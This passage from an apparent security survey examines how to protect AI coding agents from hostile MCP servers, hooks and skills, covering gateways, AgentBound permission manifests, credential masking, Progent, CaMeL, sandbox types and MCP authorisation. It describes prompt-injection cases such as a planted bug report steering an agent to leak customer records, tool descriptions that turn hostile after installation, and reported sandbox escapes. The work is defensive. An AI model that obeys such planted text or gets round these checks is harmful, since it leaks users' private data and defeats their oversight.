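|---|---|---|---|---|---|
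| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unchecked paths are probably harmless, because five only read information such as the list of tools and five don't touch any protected resource. The other six are real gaps. These system calls store and fetch data and send and receive messages, and Son plans to bring them under the gateway at a later milestone.

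Son still claims complete mediation for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools, because every function with a side effect and every tool goes through the gateway. Sandboxed code can't make system calls directly, so the six gaps appear to matter only for programs that run outside the sandbox. But a database server that runs as an ordinary program would be one of these.

Coverage is 73% of all paths, or 88% if the ten harmless ones are left out. Neither figure is a good measure of safety, since a hostile component needs only one open path. The table is more useful because it shows which paths are unchecked. Under a strict reading, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule also applies to the five read-only paths, because it covers every access. Leaving those unchecked is reasonable only if the information they reveal isn't sensitive.

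A check can still make the wrong decision about a call that passes through it. On Son's own set of 101 tool calls, the gateway caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model that rates each call, the remaining rules caught only 10 of the 37. If the model isn't available, the gateway denies every tool call.

### How to test a claim of complete mediation

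Son's revision and Zheng and Yang's control test together suggest a procedure that a company could apply to its own agents:

1. Name the effect to prevent, such as "customer records leave the company", instead of naming a tool.
2. List every path that could produce it. For the developer's laptop, these include the MCP tools, the shell, the hook, the database server's own process and the remote issue tracker.
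3. Mark each path as checked, harmless or open, and publish all three counts.
4. Send a harmless test action down each path, and confirm that the check records it and can block it.
5. Switch the check off and repeat the test. If the action is still blocked, something else was blocking it, and the earlier result was no evidence for the check.

To test for an undeclared connection, the fourth step could use a test server that answers a tool call and also contacts a machine the company owns. A gateway would log only the tool call, while a working check at the operating system boundary would also record the connection and, if configured to, block it.

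The test has to use live actions where possible. Son tested all 20 MCP tools with dry runs, in which the gateway returns a verdict but the call isn't carried out. These show that the gateway can return a verdict on each tool, but they don't by themselves show that a real call has to pass through it. Son relies on the structure of the code and a separate test with live calls to show that.

Someone can still forget a path when making the list, and no later step will reveal the mistake. Kairos reduces this risk by closing every exit from the virtual machine except a few that the monitor controls. An auditor then has to examine those exits and confirm that no others are open, which is easier than finding everything a program might do inside the machine. The list also goes out of date, because a new plugin or host feature can add a path, so the company has to repeat the test after updates.

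### What each position proves and assumes

The gateway tests show that a program can reliably stop certain bad calls if the calls reach it. They assume that harm takes the form of a tool call and that the server does what the call describes, but a hostile component may do something else.

AgentBouncer provides the best experimental evidence for putting the check at the operating system boundary, because it blocked the hidden actions of real programs before they took effect. It relies on the kernel being sound, the component running inside the supervised environment and a language model usually judging correctly. The argument for Kairos depends less on the model, because a model that judges badly still can't create a new exit from the virtual machine. But it depends on the designers having overlooked no existing exits.

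Zheng and Yang prove mathematically that, when the receiving service does the check, no protected effect occurs without a valid chain of approvals. The proof assumes complete mediation, meaning that every path to a protected effect goes through the check, so a company can't use it to show that its own set-up has no other path. The proof also applies to their abstract model, and nobody has verified that their program matches that model.

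All six systems are prototypes, and only the IntentFlow paper names a conference that has accepted it. The other five are preprints.

| System | Who built it and in what form | What its main tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | One author; Python prototype | Anything beyond three constructed attacks |
| IntentFlow | University researchers; Python prototype | A full run in which the system works out the user's intent and the risky arguments itself |
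| AgentBouncer | Two researchers; working Linux prototype | Any agent other than one coding agent |
| Kairos | University researchers; working prototype | Attacks on its real boundary |
| CONTINUITY | Two founders of a security company; simulation | Language models and real services |
| Governed MCP | One author; experimental operating system | Human attackers, and remote MCP servers reached over the web |

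To stop both the undeclared connection and a wrongful deletion, a company would need checks at the operating system boundary and the database, at least. None of these tests combined checks at two positions, so the results don't show how well the two would work together or how much ordinary work they would block.

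## Can each component be confined to the access it needs?

Users can confine a component on their own machine to particular files and network addresses, and researchers have confined existing MCP servers this way without changing them. Confinement does much less to limit harm a component causes through the access it needs for its job. A sandbox on the user's machine can't confine a remote server.

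### A declared policy for each MCP server

An Android app comes with a list of the things it may use, such as the camera, and the phone blocks the rest. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agent Execution*, apply the same idea to MCP servers in a system called AgentBound. It works in four steps:

1. The server's author supplies a manifest, a short file that describes the server and lists the general permissions it needs. The author picks these from a fixed vocabulary, with entries such as "read files" and "outgoing network access".
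2. AgentBound asks the user to make each permission specific, for example by naming a folder or a web address. The author can fill in details that never change.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container with no access to the user's files, secrets or network. It then adds the folders, environment variables and addresses that both the manifest and the user allow.
4. If the agent asks for a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

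The server needs no changes because the container restricts it from outside. In plain words, a policy for the developer's database server could be:

- **Purpose:** look up and change customer records.
- **Network:** connect to the company's database and nowhere else, and accept no incoming connections.
- **Environment variables:** read only the one that holds the database's address and password.
- **Files:** none of the developer's.
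- **Everything else:** no running other programs, and no access to the clipboard, camera or microphone.

Under this policy, the server couldn't copy the customer table to its publisher, read her source code or edit her agent's settings. Its database driver would probably still work, because AgentBound's firewall filters direct connections by address and doesn't rely on a proxy.

An AgentBound policy can restrict database access by network address, but not by table or row. Any finer limit has to come from the database account.

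### How accurate the policies were

MCP servers don't come with manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could download 296. A small model drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a larger model merged the drafts. This cost $99.25, including a second run with Android's own permissions for comparison.

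The researchers then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About three-quarters didn't reply, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 developers who accepted or rejected the manifest, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%.

In another check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The models' manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4%. Many of these matches were easy, because most servers obviously don't need most permissions, such as microphone access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

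In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models left out a permission that the researchers included. This error is safer than granting excess access because it only breaks part of the server, although a user may respond by granting too much.

The general permissions do little to separate legitimate servers from malicious ones. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the 296 servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. A server that steals login keys would request the same three permissions. Most of the protection therefore depends on the user carefully choosing specific folders and addresses in the second step.

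### Attacks that AgentBound blocked

Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tried to steal the user's private login key. It succeeded when it ran normally. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with its file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

The researchers also used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBound can stop eight of the attacks and some forms of a ninth, which combines several attacks. It can't stop four others, which mislead the model or exploit a flaw in how the server handles data. The researchers left out one server because they considered its attack too artificial.

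These results show what a good policy can do, but not how often users would have one. The researchers wrote or checked the policies, and one of the testers gave the consent, whereas a user in a hurry might have approved access to a whole home folder.

AgentBound also applies its firewall rules only after installing the server's package, so they don't cover code that runs during installation. OX Security found such code in 16% of the MCP servers it flagged, so this gap could matter in practice.

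The container is unlikely to slow a server enough to deter anyone from using it. It added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to the server's startup time. After that, a typical operation such as reading a file took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

### Tokens limited to one service

A container can stop the database server from reading other programs' secrets, but the server still has its own password. A company can limit the damage the server can do by giving it a scoped token, a credential that works only for certain actions at one service.

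As of September 2026, OpenAI tells companies using its Agents API to give the environment where the agent's code runs a key that can only connect that environment to the service. The agent's code can read this key, but someone who stole it couldn't use it for anything else. The company's main key, which can start sessions and run models, stays outside the environment.

Companies can go further and keep the secret out of the component's reach. OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the secret to approved requests on their way out. The agent's code can access any secret placed inside the environment, even one that came from a secure store.

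### Credential masking in Claude Code

Claude Code has a broker of this kind for shell commands, which Anthropic calls credential masking. Suppose the script in the developer's database skill also reports each check to the issue tracker, using a token stored in an environment variable. As of 21 October 2026, masking works like this:

1. Claude Code gives the script a placeholder instead of the token.
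2. The script puts the placeholder in its request to the tracker.
3. The sandbox's proxy decrypts the request and checks that its destination is one where the user allows this token.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

The script holds a placeholder instead of the token and can still log in to the tracker. If the script writes the placeholder to a log or sends it to a stranger, nobody can use it to log in elsewhere.

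To set this up, the user must list each credential, since Claude Code protects none by default, and turn on the proxy's decryption, which is still experimental. If she forgets to turn on decryption, the tracker receives the placeholder and the login fails, but nothing leaks. If she doesn't name the destinations for a token, the proxy will add that token to requests to every domain on her allowed list.

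Credentials stored in files are harder to mask. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks the file, so tools that log in with it stop working. On Linux, the user can supply a pattern that picks out the secret in the file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable, with the real secret still in it. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent, and recommends blocking the file if the pattern might miss a secret.

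Masking covers only sandboxed shell commands, so the developer's local database server still receives its real password. Masking also wouldn't help a script whose database driver ignores the proxy. A separate setting strips credentials from every process that Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not, but a process that needs a credential would then have to get it some other way.

### What an allowed request can still do

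The proxy checks where a request is going but not what it would do, so a hostile version of the script could use the tracker token while running, perhaps to close every open issue, even though it couldn't steal the token. Masking still helps, because this misuse is possible only through the developer's proxy, whereas a stolen token works until someone revokes it.

A narrower token would reduce the misuse. If the token only allowed comments on one project, the script couldn't close issues. The script could still paste private source code into a comment, though, because any service that accepts text can be used to send data out.

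The risk is greater for services where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to send out stolen data. It also warns that a program may get past the proxy's default check on domain names by misstating its destination.

### Short-lived agents and separated apps

Containers and tokens restrict programs. Other designs restrict what the model can do after a component has misled it, mostly by limiting the information or tools it has at that moment.

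Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a framework that divides the agent in two. A persistent agent stores the user's long-term profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it creates a short-lived agent to communicate with them.

Before the short-lived agent starts, a "data minimizer" selects the information it needs. In the duplicate-customer example, that might be the bug report and the two matching records. A firewall with fixed rules checks every message between the short-lived agent and outside services, and a filter checks its answer before the persistent agent reads it. The short-lived agent then disappears, along with any hostile instructions it has picked up, so those instructions can't affect the next task.

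Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox stayed useful while substantially reducing privacy risks. But language models adjust the minimizer's policy by trial and error, so only the firewall sets a fixed limit. The framework also controls only what the agent hands to a tool, so it wouldn't stop a local server's process from opening files by itself.

An earlier system, *IsolateGPT* (2024), ran each app of an LLM-based system in isolation, much as a phone separates its apps. The user had to confirm risky steps, such as one app communicating with another. The code was released and became an add-on for LlamaIndex. *IsolateGPT* predates MCP, so its results are mainly of historical interest. But asking the user to confirm communication between apps would also suit the case of the planted bug report, where the danger is customer data moving from the database to the tracker.

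### Progent's permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a new set of permissions for each task. These permissions are rules that depend on both the tool's name and its arguments, for example "allow messages to Alice only". A fixed procedure checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes, and planted text could influence these. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

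A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

For the duplicate customer, the first policy might allow lookups and the deletion of one record by its number. Once the agent finds the duplicate, Progent can narrow the deletion rule to that record without approval. If the planted bug report leads the model to propose posting a comment, the solver detects that this would add a permission, and Progent requests approval. This works well if the database server has a separate deletion tool. If one tool accepts any statement, the rule must recognise safe statements by their text, which is much harder.

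Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, every expansion approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, every expansion approved | 70.3% | 3.9% |

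Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before seeing any untrusted data. The solver contributed little to the main results because the tests approved every expansion it found, to imitate a careless user. It did help keep approval prompts rare. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a user might still be paying attention when a prompt appears.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its restrictions when it updates them. The solver addresses this problem only if someone reviews the updates that loosen restrictions. The same paper notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that changes the agent's written answer.

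AgentDojo also has flaws. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text replaces the details of a bill the user wants paid, so no agent could complete the task. This flaw affects the scores for usefulness during attacks more than the attack success rates.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that calls the tools. A separate, quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as the bug report, but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and can apply a security policy before each call.

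In the running example, the program might fetch the bug report, have the quarantined model extract the customer's name, look up the records and delete the newer one. A planted instruction to post customer records would have no effect, because the program has no step for posting comments. But planted text could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong name, and the program would then delete someone else's record unless a policy stopped it.

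*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. In the latest evaluation, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

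The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

This protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

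For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a drawback and no measured benefit. It may still be useful, because the attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. A structural limit on the plan should hold up better against such attackers than a model's own resistance. The tests also used no security policies, so they measured only how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well it protects the data that moves within it.

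CaMeL's guarantee assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted, and Progent makes the same assumption because its first policy relies on the list of available tools. This matters for third-party components because their authors write those descriptions, and Trail of Bits found that a hostile description could change how a model used other servers' tools. The tests above planted their instructions in data, so they don't show how well either design would work against a deceptive description.

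### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

The guidance from NVIDIA's AI Red Team is more practical. As of January 2026, NVIDIA lists three controls as mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more:

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known, approved places | Required | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Other programs automatically run or obey some of those files |
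| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Hooks, skills and local MCP settings can start code outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Brings hooks and local MCP servers inside the boundary |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Limits the harm from a flaw in the kernel |
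| Require approval for each exception, every time | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover many later actions |
| Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended | The agent can't leak a secret it doesn't hold |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from building up inside it |

NVIDIA's strictest recommendation is that agents should not be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval. The user has to edit them directly. Otherwise, a malicious hook in a shared repository could affect everyone who copies the project.

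The list is based on the team's experience, and NVIDIA gives no measurements of how much each control helps. The list also focuses on cases where planted text misleads the model. Against hostile components, sandboxing everything the editor starts seems as important as the mandatory controls. If the controls apply only to the shell, they won't cover the developer's database server.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

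A sandbox's strength depends largely on what the confined program still shares with the host machine. The kernel matters most because it enforces the limits on every program that runs on it.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What could let a program out |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The kernel, and any of the host's files that the rules leave open | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules |
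| Container | The kernel, plus any folders and connections the user attaches | A kernel flaw or an attachment that gives too much access |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up, plus any folders and connections the user attaches | A flaw in that software or an attachment that gives too much access |

A process sandbox is the easiest to add to an existing tool, and it is probably enough for a non-malicious program that may malfunction. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is the better choice for code from an unknown author. NVIDIA also suggests lightweight versions, such as Kata Containers, which run a container inside its own small virtual machine.

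The access users allow through a sandbox can matter more than the type of sandbox. A virtual machine with the developer's home folder attached and an open network connection protects her login keys less than a process sandbox that blocks both. Anthropic similarly warns that a sandboxed command with access to Docker's control channel effectively has access to the whole host.

In July 2026 Pillar Security reported weaknesses in the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The weaknesses arose mostly because trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on what the agent had written. Cursor and OpenAI fixed their weaknesses, while Google left Antigravity's unpatched, according to Punto Informatico's *Fuga dalla sandbox*.

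### The harm that remains

Even a careful developer who combined these methods would leave each component with some power to do harm:

| Component | Narrow access that still lets it work | Harm it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local database server | One database address, and an account limited to the customer table | Delete or falsify customer records |
| Formatting hook | The source files, with no network | Insert harmful code that someone later runs |
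| Skill's script | The project folder, the database and a masked token for the tracker | Change the database, or post private data to the tracker |
| Remote issue tracker | A token for one project, and only the text the task requires | Keep or misuse that text, or return misleading results |

Confinement can't remove the harms in the last column, because each one uses access that the component needs. An account that can delete one duplicate customer record can usually delete all customer records, unless the database has its own check. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as tricking an agent into preferring one seller's product among several valid options.

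Real policies will often be broader than those in the table. The developer may not know which addresses a server needs, and the server's author has little reason to keep the list short. A policy that fits the current version may be too broad for the next one if the author moves a feature elsewhere and nobody removes the old permission.

Remote servers are the largest gap in confinement. OX Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers. AgentBound's container, Claude Code's sandbox and NVIDIA's controls cannot restrict the code on those servers. The developer can limit only the token she issues, the data her agent sends and what the agent may do with the reply.

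## How can a platform withdraw exemptions without breaking its plugins?

Earlier platforms withdrew exemptions in stages. They applied the stricter rule to new components first, gave old ones a way to keep working, and later set a deadline or a minimum standard. This approach suits components that run on the user's machine, but it works less well for remote MCP servers, whose publishers can replace the code at any time.

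### Windows libraries and memory protection

Microsoft introduced two protections against attackers who use a bug to take control of a program. Data Execution Prevention (DEP), introduced in 2004, stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), added in Windows Vista, loads code at unpredictable addresses, so attackers can't easily find instructions to reuse. Some older software needed fixed addresses, so ASLR covered only programs and libraries whose makers had opted in.

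A program can load dozens of libraries, and a single one without ASLR gives an attacker known addresses. Microsoft's *SDL Progress Report*, which covers 2004 to 2010, surveyed 41 popular consumer programs. About 70% fully supported DEP, but only about a third fully supported ASLR.

Microsoft replaced a broad exemption from DEP with a narrow fix. Internet Explorer 7 left DEP off by default because DEP made several popular add-ons crash. Many of these add-ons used an old version of ATL, a Microsoft code library that generated small pieces of code in data memory. Microsoft changed Windows to handle that one pattern, and Internet Explorer 8 turned DEP on by default. Windows offers 64-bit programs no exemption from DEP.

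Exemptions from ASLR took longer to withdraw. Microsoft's build tools began to opt new libraries in automatically, and Internet Explorer 10 forced randomisation on libraries that had never opted in. Forced randomisation breaks some old software, so Windows leaves it off for most programs and lets administrators turn it on.

### Android apps that targeted an old version

Android developers declare which version of Android their app targets. If the phone runs a newer version, Android switches off some newer behaviour for that app, including some security changes. For example, Android 6 began to ask users for access to the camera or contacts when an app needed it, but apps that targeted an older version still received all their permissions at installation. A developer could therefore avoid the new prompts by targeting an older version.

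*Target Fragmentation in Android Apps* (Mutchler et al., 2016) analysed 1,232,696 free apps collected between May 2012 and December 2015. It found that 93% of current apps targeted an outdated version of Android, and that the average app was 686 days behind. Neglect of old apps doesn't fully explain this, because 79% were already out of date on the day their developers uploaded them.

Google then used its app store to enforce a minimum target version, which it has kept raising. From August 2018, new apps on Google Play had to target a version of Android released the year before, and updates to existing apps had to do the same from November. In 2023, Android 14 also began blocking new installations of apps that target versions older than Android 6, because malware used old targets to avoid the permission prompts. Such apps keep working after an upgrade if they are already on the phone.

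Android also softened the change for old apps. If a user withdraws a permission from an app that wasn't designed for this, Android can give the app empty data instead of an error. But new users gradually lose access to apps that nobody updates. Developers who did update their apps had to rework features that newer versions of Android restrict, such as background tasks.

### Browser extensions

Firefox extensions originally ran with the browser's full privileges. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 22 didn't need full privileges. The paper also describes Chrome's design, which makes each extension declare its permissions in a manifest and separates the code that touches web pages from the code that holds privileges. This design reduced the damage a flaw could do but didn't remove the flaws. Carlini,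 Felt and Wagner (2012) found 70 vulnerabilities across 40 of the 100 Chrome extensions they sampled.

Under Manifest V2, the second version of Chrome's extension rules, an extension could run code it downloaded after Google's review. It could also inspect and block each web request as it happened. Manifest V3 bans downloaded code and, for most extensions, replaces live blocking with lists of rules that the browser applies.

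Google stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022 and planned to disable existing ones a year later, but it postponed that date. By May 2024, according to Google, more than 85% of actively maintained extensions had moved to Manifest V3. Google began disabling the remaining V2 extensions for ordinary users in October 2024 and finished in 2025.

The best-known extension that the change broke was uBlock Origin, an ad blocker with tens of millions of users that depended on live blocking. Its author now offers a less capable version for Chrome. Many users doubted Google's security argument because Google earns most of its money from advertising. The maker of an agent host could face the same suspicion if it restricted third-party tools that compete with its own.

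### Methods that carry over to local components

The table applies the methods from these three cases to one exemption, the local MCP server that runs outside the sandbox.

| Method | Earlier use | Possible equivalent for a local MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default for new components | Build tools opted new Windows libraries into ASLR | Sandbox every newly installed server and leave existing ones alone at first |
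| Compatibility mode | Windows handled old ATL code; Android supplied empty data | Let a database driver connect directly to one named address |
| Deadline | Chrome disabled Manifest V2 extensions | Announce when unsandboxed servers will stop starting |
| Store requirement | Google Play raised its minimum target version | List only servers that come with a manifest, as AgentBound's do |
| Administrator enforcement | Companies could force ASLR, or keep Manifest V2 for longer | Use managed settings to require the sandbox early, or to exempt one server until a set date |

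A compatibility mode has to be narrower than the exemption it replaces. The developer's database server needs one network connection that the proxy can't carry, so the host could allow that connection and still block the server's access to her source code and login keys. If the host let "incompatible" servers run unsandboxed, their authors would have no reason to change them, as happened with Android's target versions.

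The Android figures also suggest that authors don't update without pressure, since most uploaded new apps that targeted old Android versions when nothing stopped them. Google Play's requirement put pressure on authors directly, because they wanted to reach new users. Direct pressure matters for MCP servers too, because their authors lose little when an agent fails. None of the three histories was an experiment, so they can't show how much each method contributed.

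### Where agent tools differ

Windows can read a flag in a library's file, Android can read an app's target version, and Google can scan an extension before listing it. The developer's remote issue tracker gives her host no file to inspect, so none of these checks would detect a change to its code. Chrome could ban remotely hosted code, but the same ban in an agent host would exclude every remote MCP server.

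The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a demonstration of this problem in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). A malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. The NSA warns more generally that a server's capabilities or data access can often change after the user connects it, without a new approval.

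A host can tie each approval to the tool definitions the user saw. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes this easier, although for other reasons. According to its changelog, a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, and servers should return it in a fixed order so that hosts can cache it. A host could store a fingerprint of the tool list and suspend "always allow" when the fingerprint changes, but the changelog does not require this. Like ARM's comparison of input formats, this check would miss a change to a tool's code that left its definition the same, so approvals of sensitive tools would also need to expire after a while.

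Control is also more scattered than on Android. Google runs both Android and its main app store, but one MCP server may serve hosts from several rival companies. Users can often add a server by its address without visiting a marketplace. If only one host maker tightened its rules, some users would move to another host. The protocol's maintainers can change the specification, but they can't switch off a server that doesn't follow it.

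The developer may also replace a withdrawn exemption with another. If her database server stopped working in the sandbox, she might let the model query the database through a shell command excluded from the sandbox. A maker therefore has to test both that the server starts and that the agent can still do its tasks after the change.

### What MCP requires on authorisation

Authorisation determines which client may use a server and for what. MCP bases it on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program a limited token instead of her password. An authorisation server issues the token after the user agrees, and the MCP server checks it. The maintainers have tightened these rules in every revision since the first:

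| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | First full framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must request each token for one named server, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions when they need them, and have another way to find the authorisation server |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server answered, if it identifies itself, and can't reuse their credentials with a different one |

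All of this is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers reached over the web "should" follow the rules if they support authorisation. It says that local servers that communicate through a process's standard input and output (stdio) should not follow them and should instead take their credentials from the environment, as the developer's database server does with its password.

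If a remote server does use authorisation, many of the rules are binding. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it may not pass the client's token to another service. The publisher of the issue tracker therefore can't legitimately accept a token for her company's payroll system, or forward her tracker token to a partner.

Under a weaker rule, clients should begin with a token that grants only the permissions they need. If the tracker refuses an action for lack of permission, it can name the missing permission, and the client should then request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This avoids repeated prompts, but the token's permissions can only grow, and the specification doesn't describe a step for removing them afterwards. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, includes this kind of "scope creep" in its MCP Top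 10, a list it started in 2025.

Because authorisation is optional, many servers don't require it. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers in May 2026, of which 40.55% offered tools to anyone who connected. Some of these may serve only public information, such as weather forecasts, so the figure doesn't show how many put private data at risk. Waxell points out that a server without authorisation still conforms to the specification, so a conformance test wouldn't detect that it's missing.

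### How the 2026 revision phases out old features

The maintainers also adopted a formal policy for removing features. Each feature is now active, deprecated or removed, and at least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release candidate announcement, presents the policy as a way for the protocol to evolve "without breaking what you've built".

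MCP's older method of connecting to remote servers shows why a deadline helps. The maintainers replaced it in March 2025 but set no formal schedule for removing it. In July 2026 they placed it under the new policy, with what their Model Context Protocol announcement calls a "year-long offramp", so the old method will probably remain in use for more than two years after its replacement appeared.

The July revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, through which a client registers itself automatically with an authorisation server. Under the replacement method, the client publishes a metadata document at a web address, and the authorisation server can fetch and check it. The old method remains available for authorisation servers that don't support the new one, but the maintainers intend to remove it in a later version.

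The check on who issued a response goes through similar stages. In July 2026, authorisation servers "should" identify themselves in each response. If a response lacks this identification, the client must reject it if the server has announced that it identifies itself, and otherwise carries on. A later revision is expected to make identification compulsory for all authorisation servers. Until then, a server's operator can avoid the check by not announcing support, much as Android developers could avoid restrictions by choosing an old target.

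Hosts and servers also adopt new revisions slowly. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the June 2025 revision was still more widely implemented than the November revision. Anthropic announced on release day, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), that support was still rolling out across its products. The 2026-07-28 revision requires clients to accept results from servers that use earlier versions. This keeps old servers working, but a host has to decide how long to accept their weaker security rules.

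Other changes help organisations that already check tool calls. Remote requests must now carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The gateway still has to read the arguments to judge what a particular call would do.

Servers can also ask for confirmation more easily, which removes a technical excuse for skipping it. A tool can return a question instead of a result, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer. In the maintainers' announcement, the database company Supabase says it can now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data, which its servers couldn't easily do before.

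### The NSA's advice to organisations

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, two months before the new revision, and concluded that MCP's security depends more on careful implementation than on guarantees in the protocol. Some of its criticisms concerned sessions, which the protocol did not tie to a user's identity. The July revision removed protocol-level sessions, but a server that needs to keep data between calls now issues its own handle, a reference that the model passes back as an argument. If a server treated possession of a handle as proof of identity, a stolen handle could cause much the same trouble as a stolen session.

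Other criticisms still apply. The NSA objected that the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or rotate, and that many implementations keep only minimal logs. It also described a GitHub server that had blanket access to users' repositories, which the users had granted. Researchers showed that an agent could be led to copy private material into a public repository without exceeding that access.

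For organisations, the NSA recommends, among other things:

- sandboxing each tool and explicitly denying it any files or networks it doesn't need;
- sending outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only specified addresses;
- keeping an inventory of MCP servers, with their versions and known flaws;
- scanning the company's own network for servers that nobody approved.

OWASP lists the same concern about unapproved servers, which it calls "shadow" servers. An inventory is also a practical first step towards withdrawing an exemption, because a company needs to know which servers depend on the exemption to set a sensible deadline. The NSA adds that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. A deadline would probably break some of these permanently, as it did with abandoned Android apps, so the company would need to find replacements or take over the code.

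The NSA also prefers local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. Anyone following this advice also needs to follow the NSA's recommendation on sandboxing, because an agent's own sandbox may not cover local servers. Claude Code, for example, runs them outside its sandbox.

### OX Security's dispute with Anthropic

MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) start local servers by running whatever command they receive. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a systemic vulnerability, because developers who build on the SDKs inherit the behaviour without noticing.

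The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that users of the agent's web interface could supply the command for a local server, and the machine hosting the service then ran it. The service did not check who could set the command. OX reports running commands on six live production platforms and finding serious flaws in ten products. It marked three of the ten as patched when it published its list.

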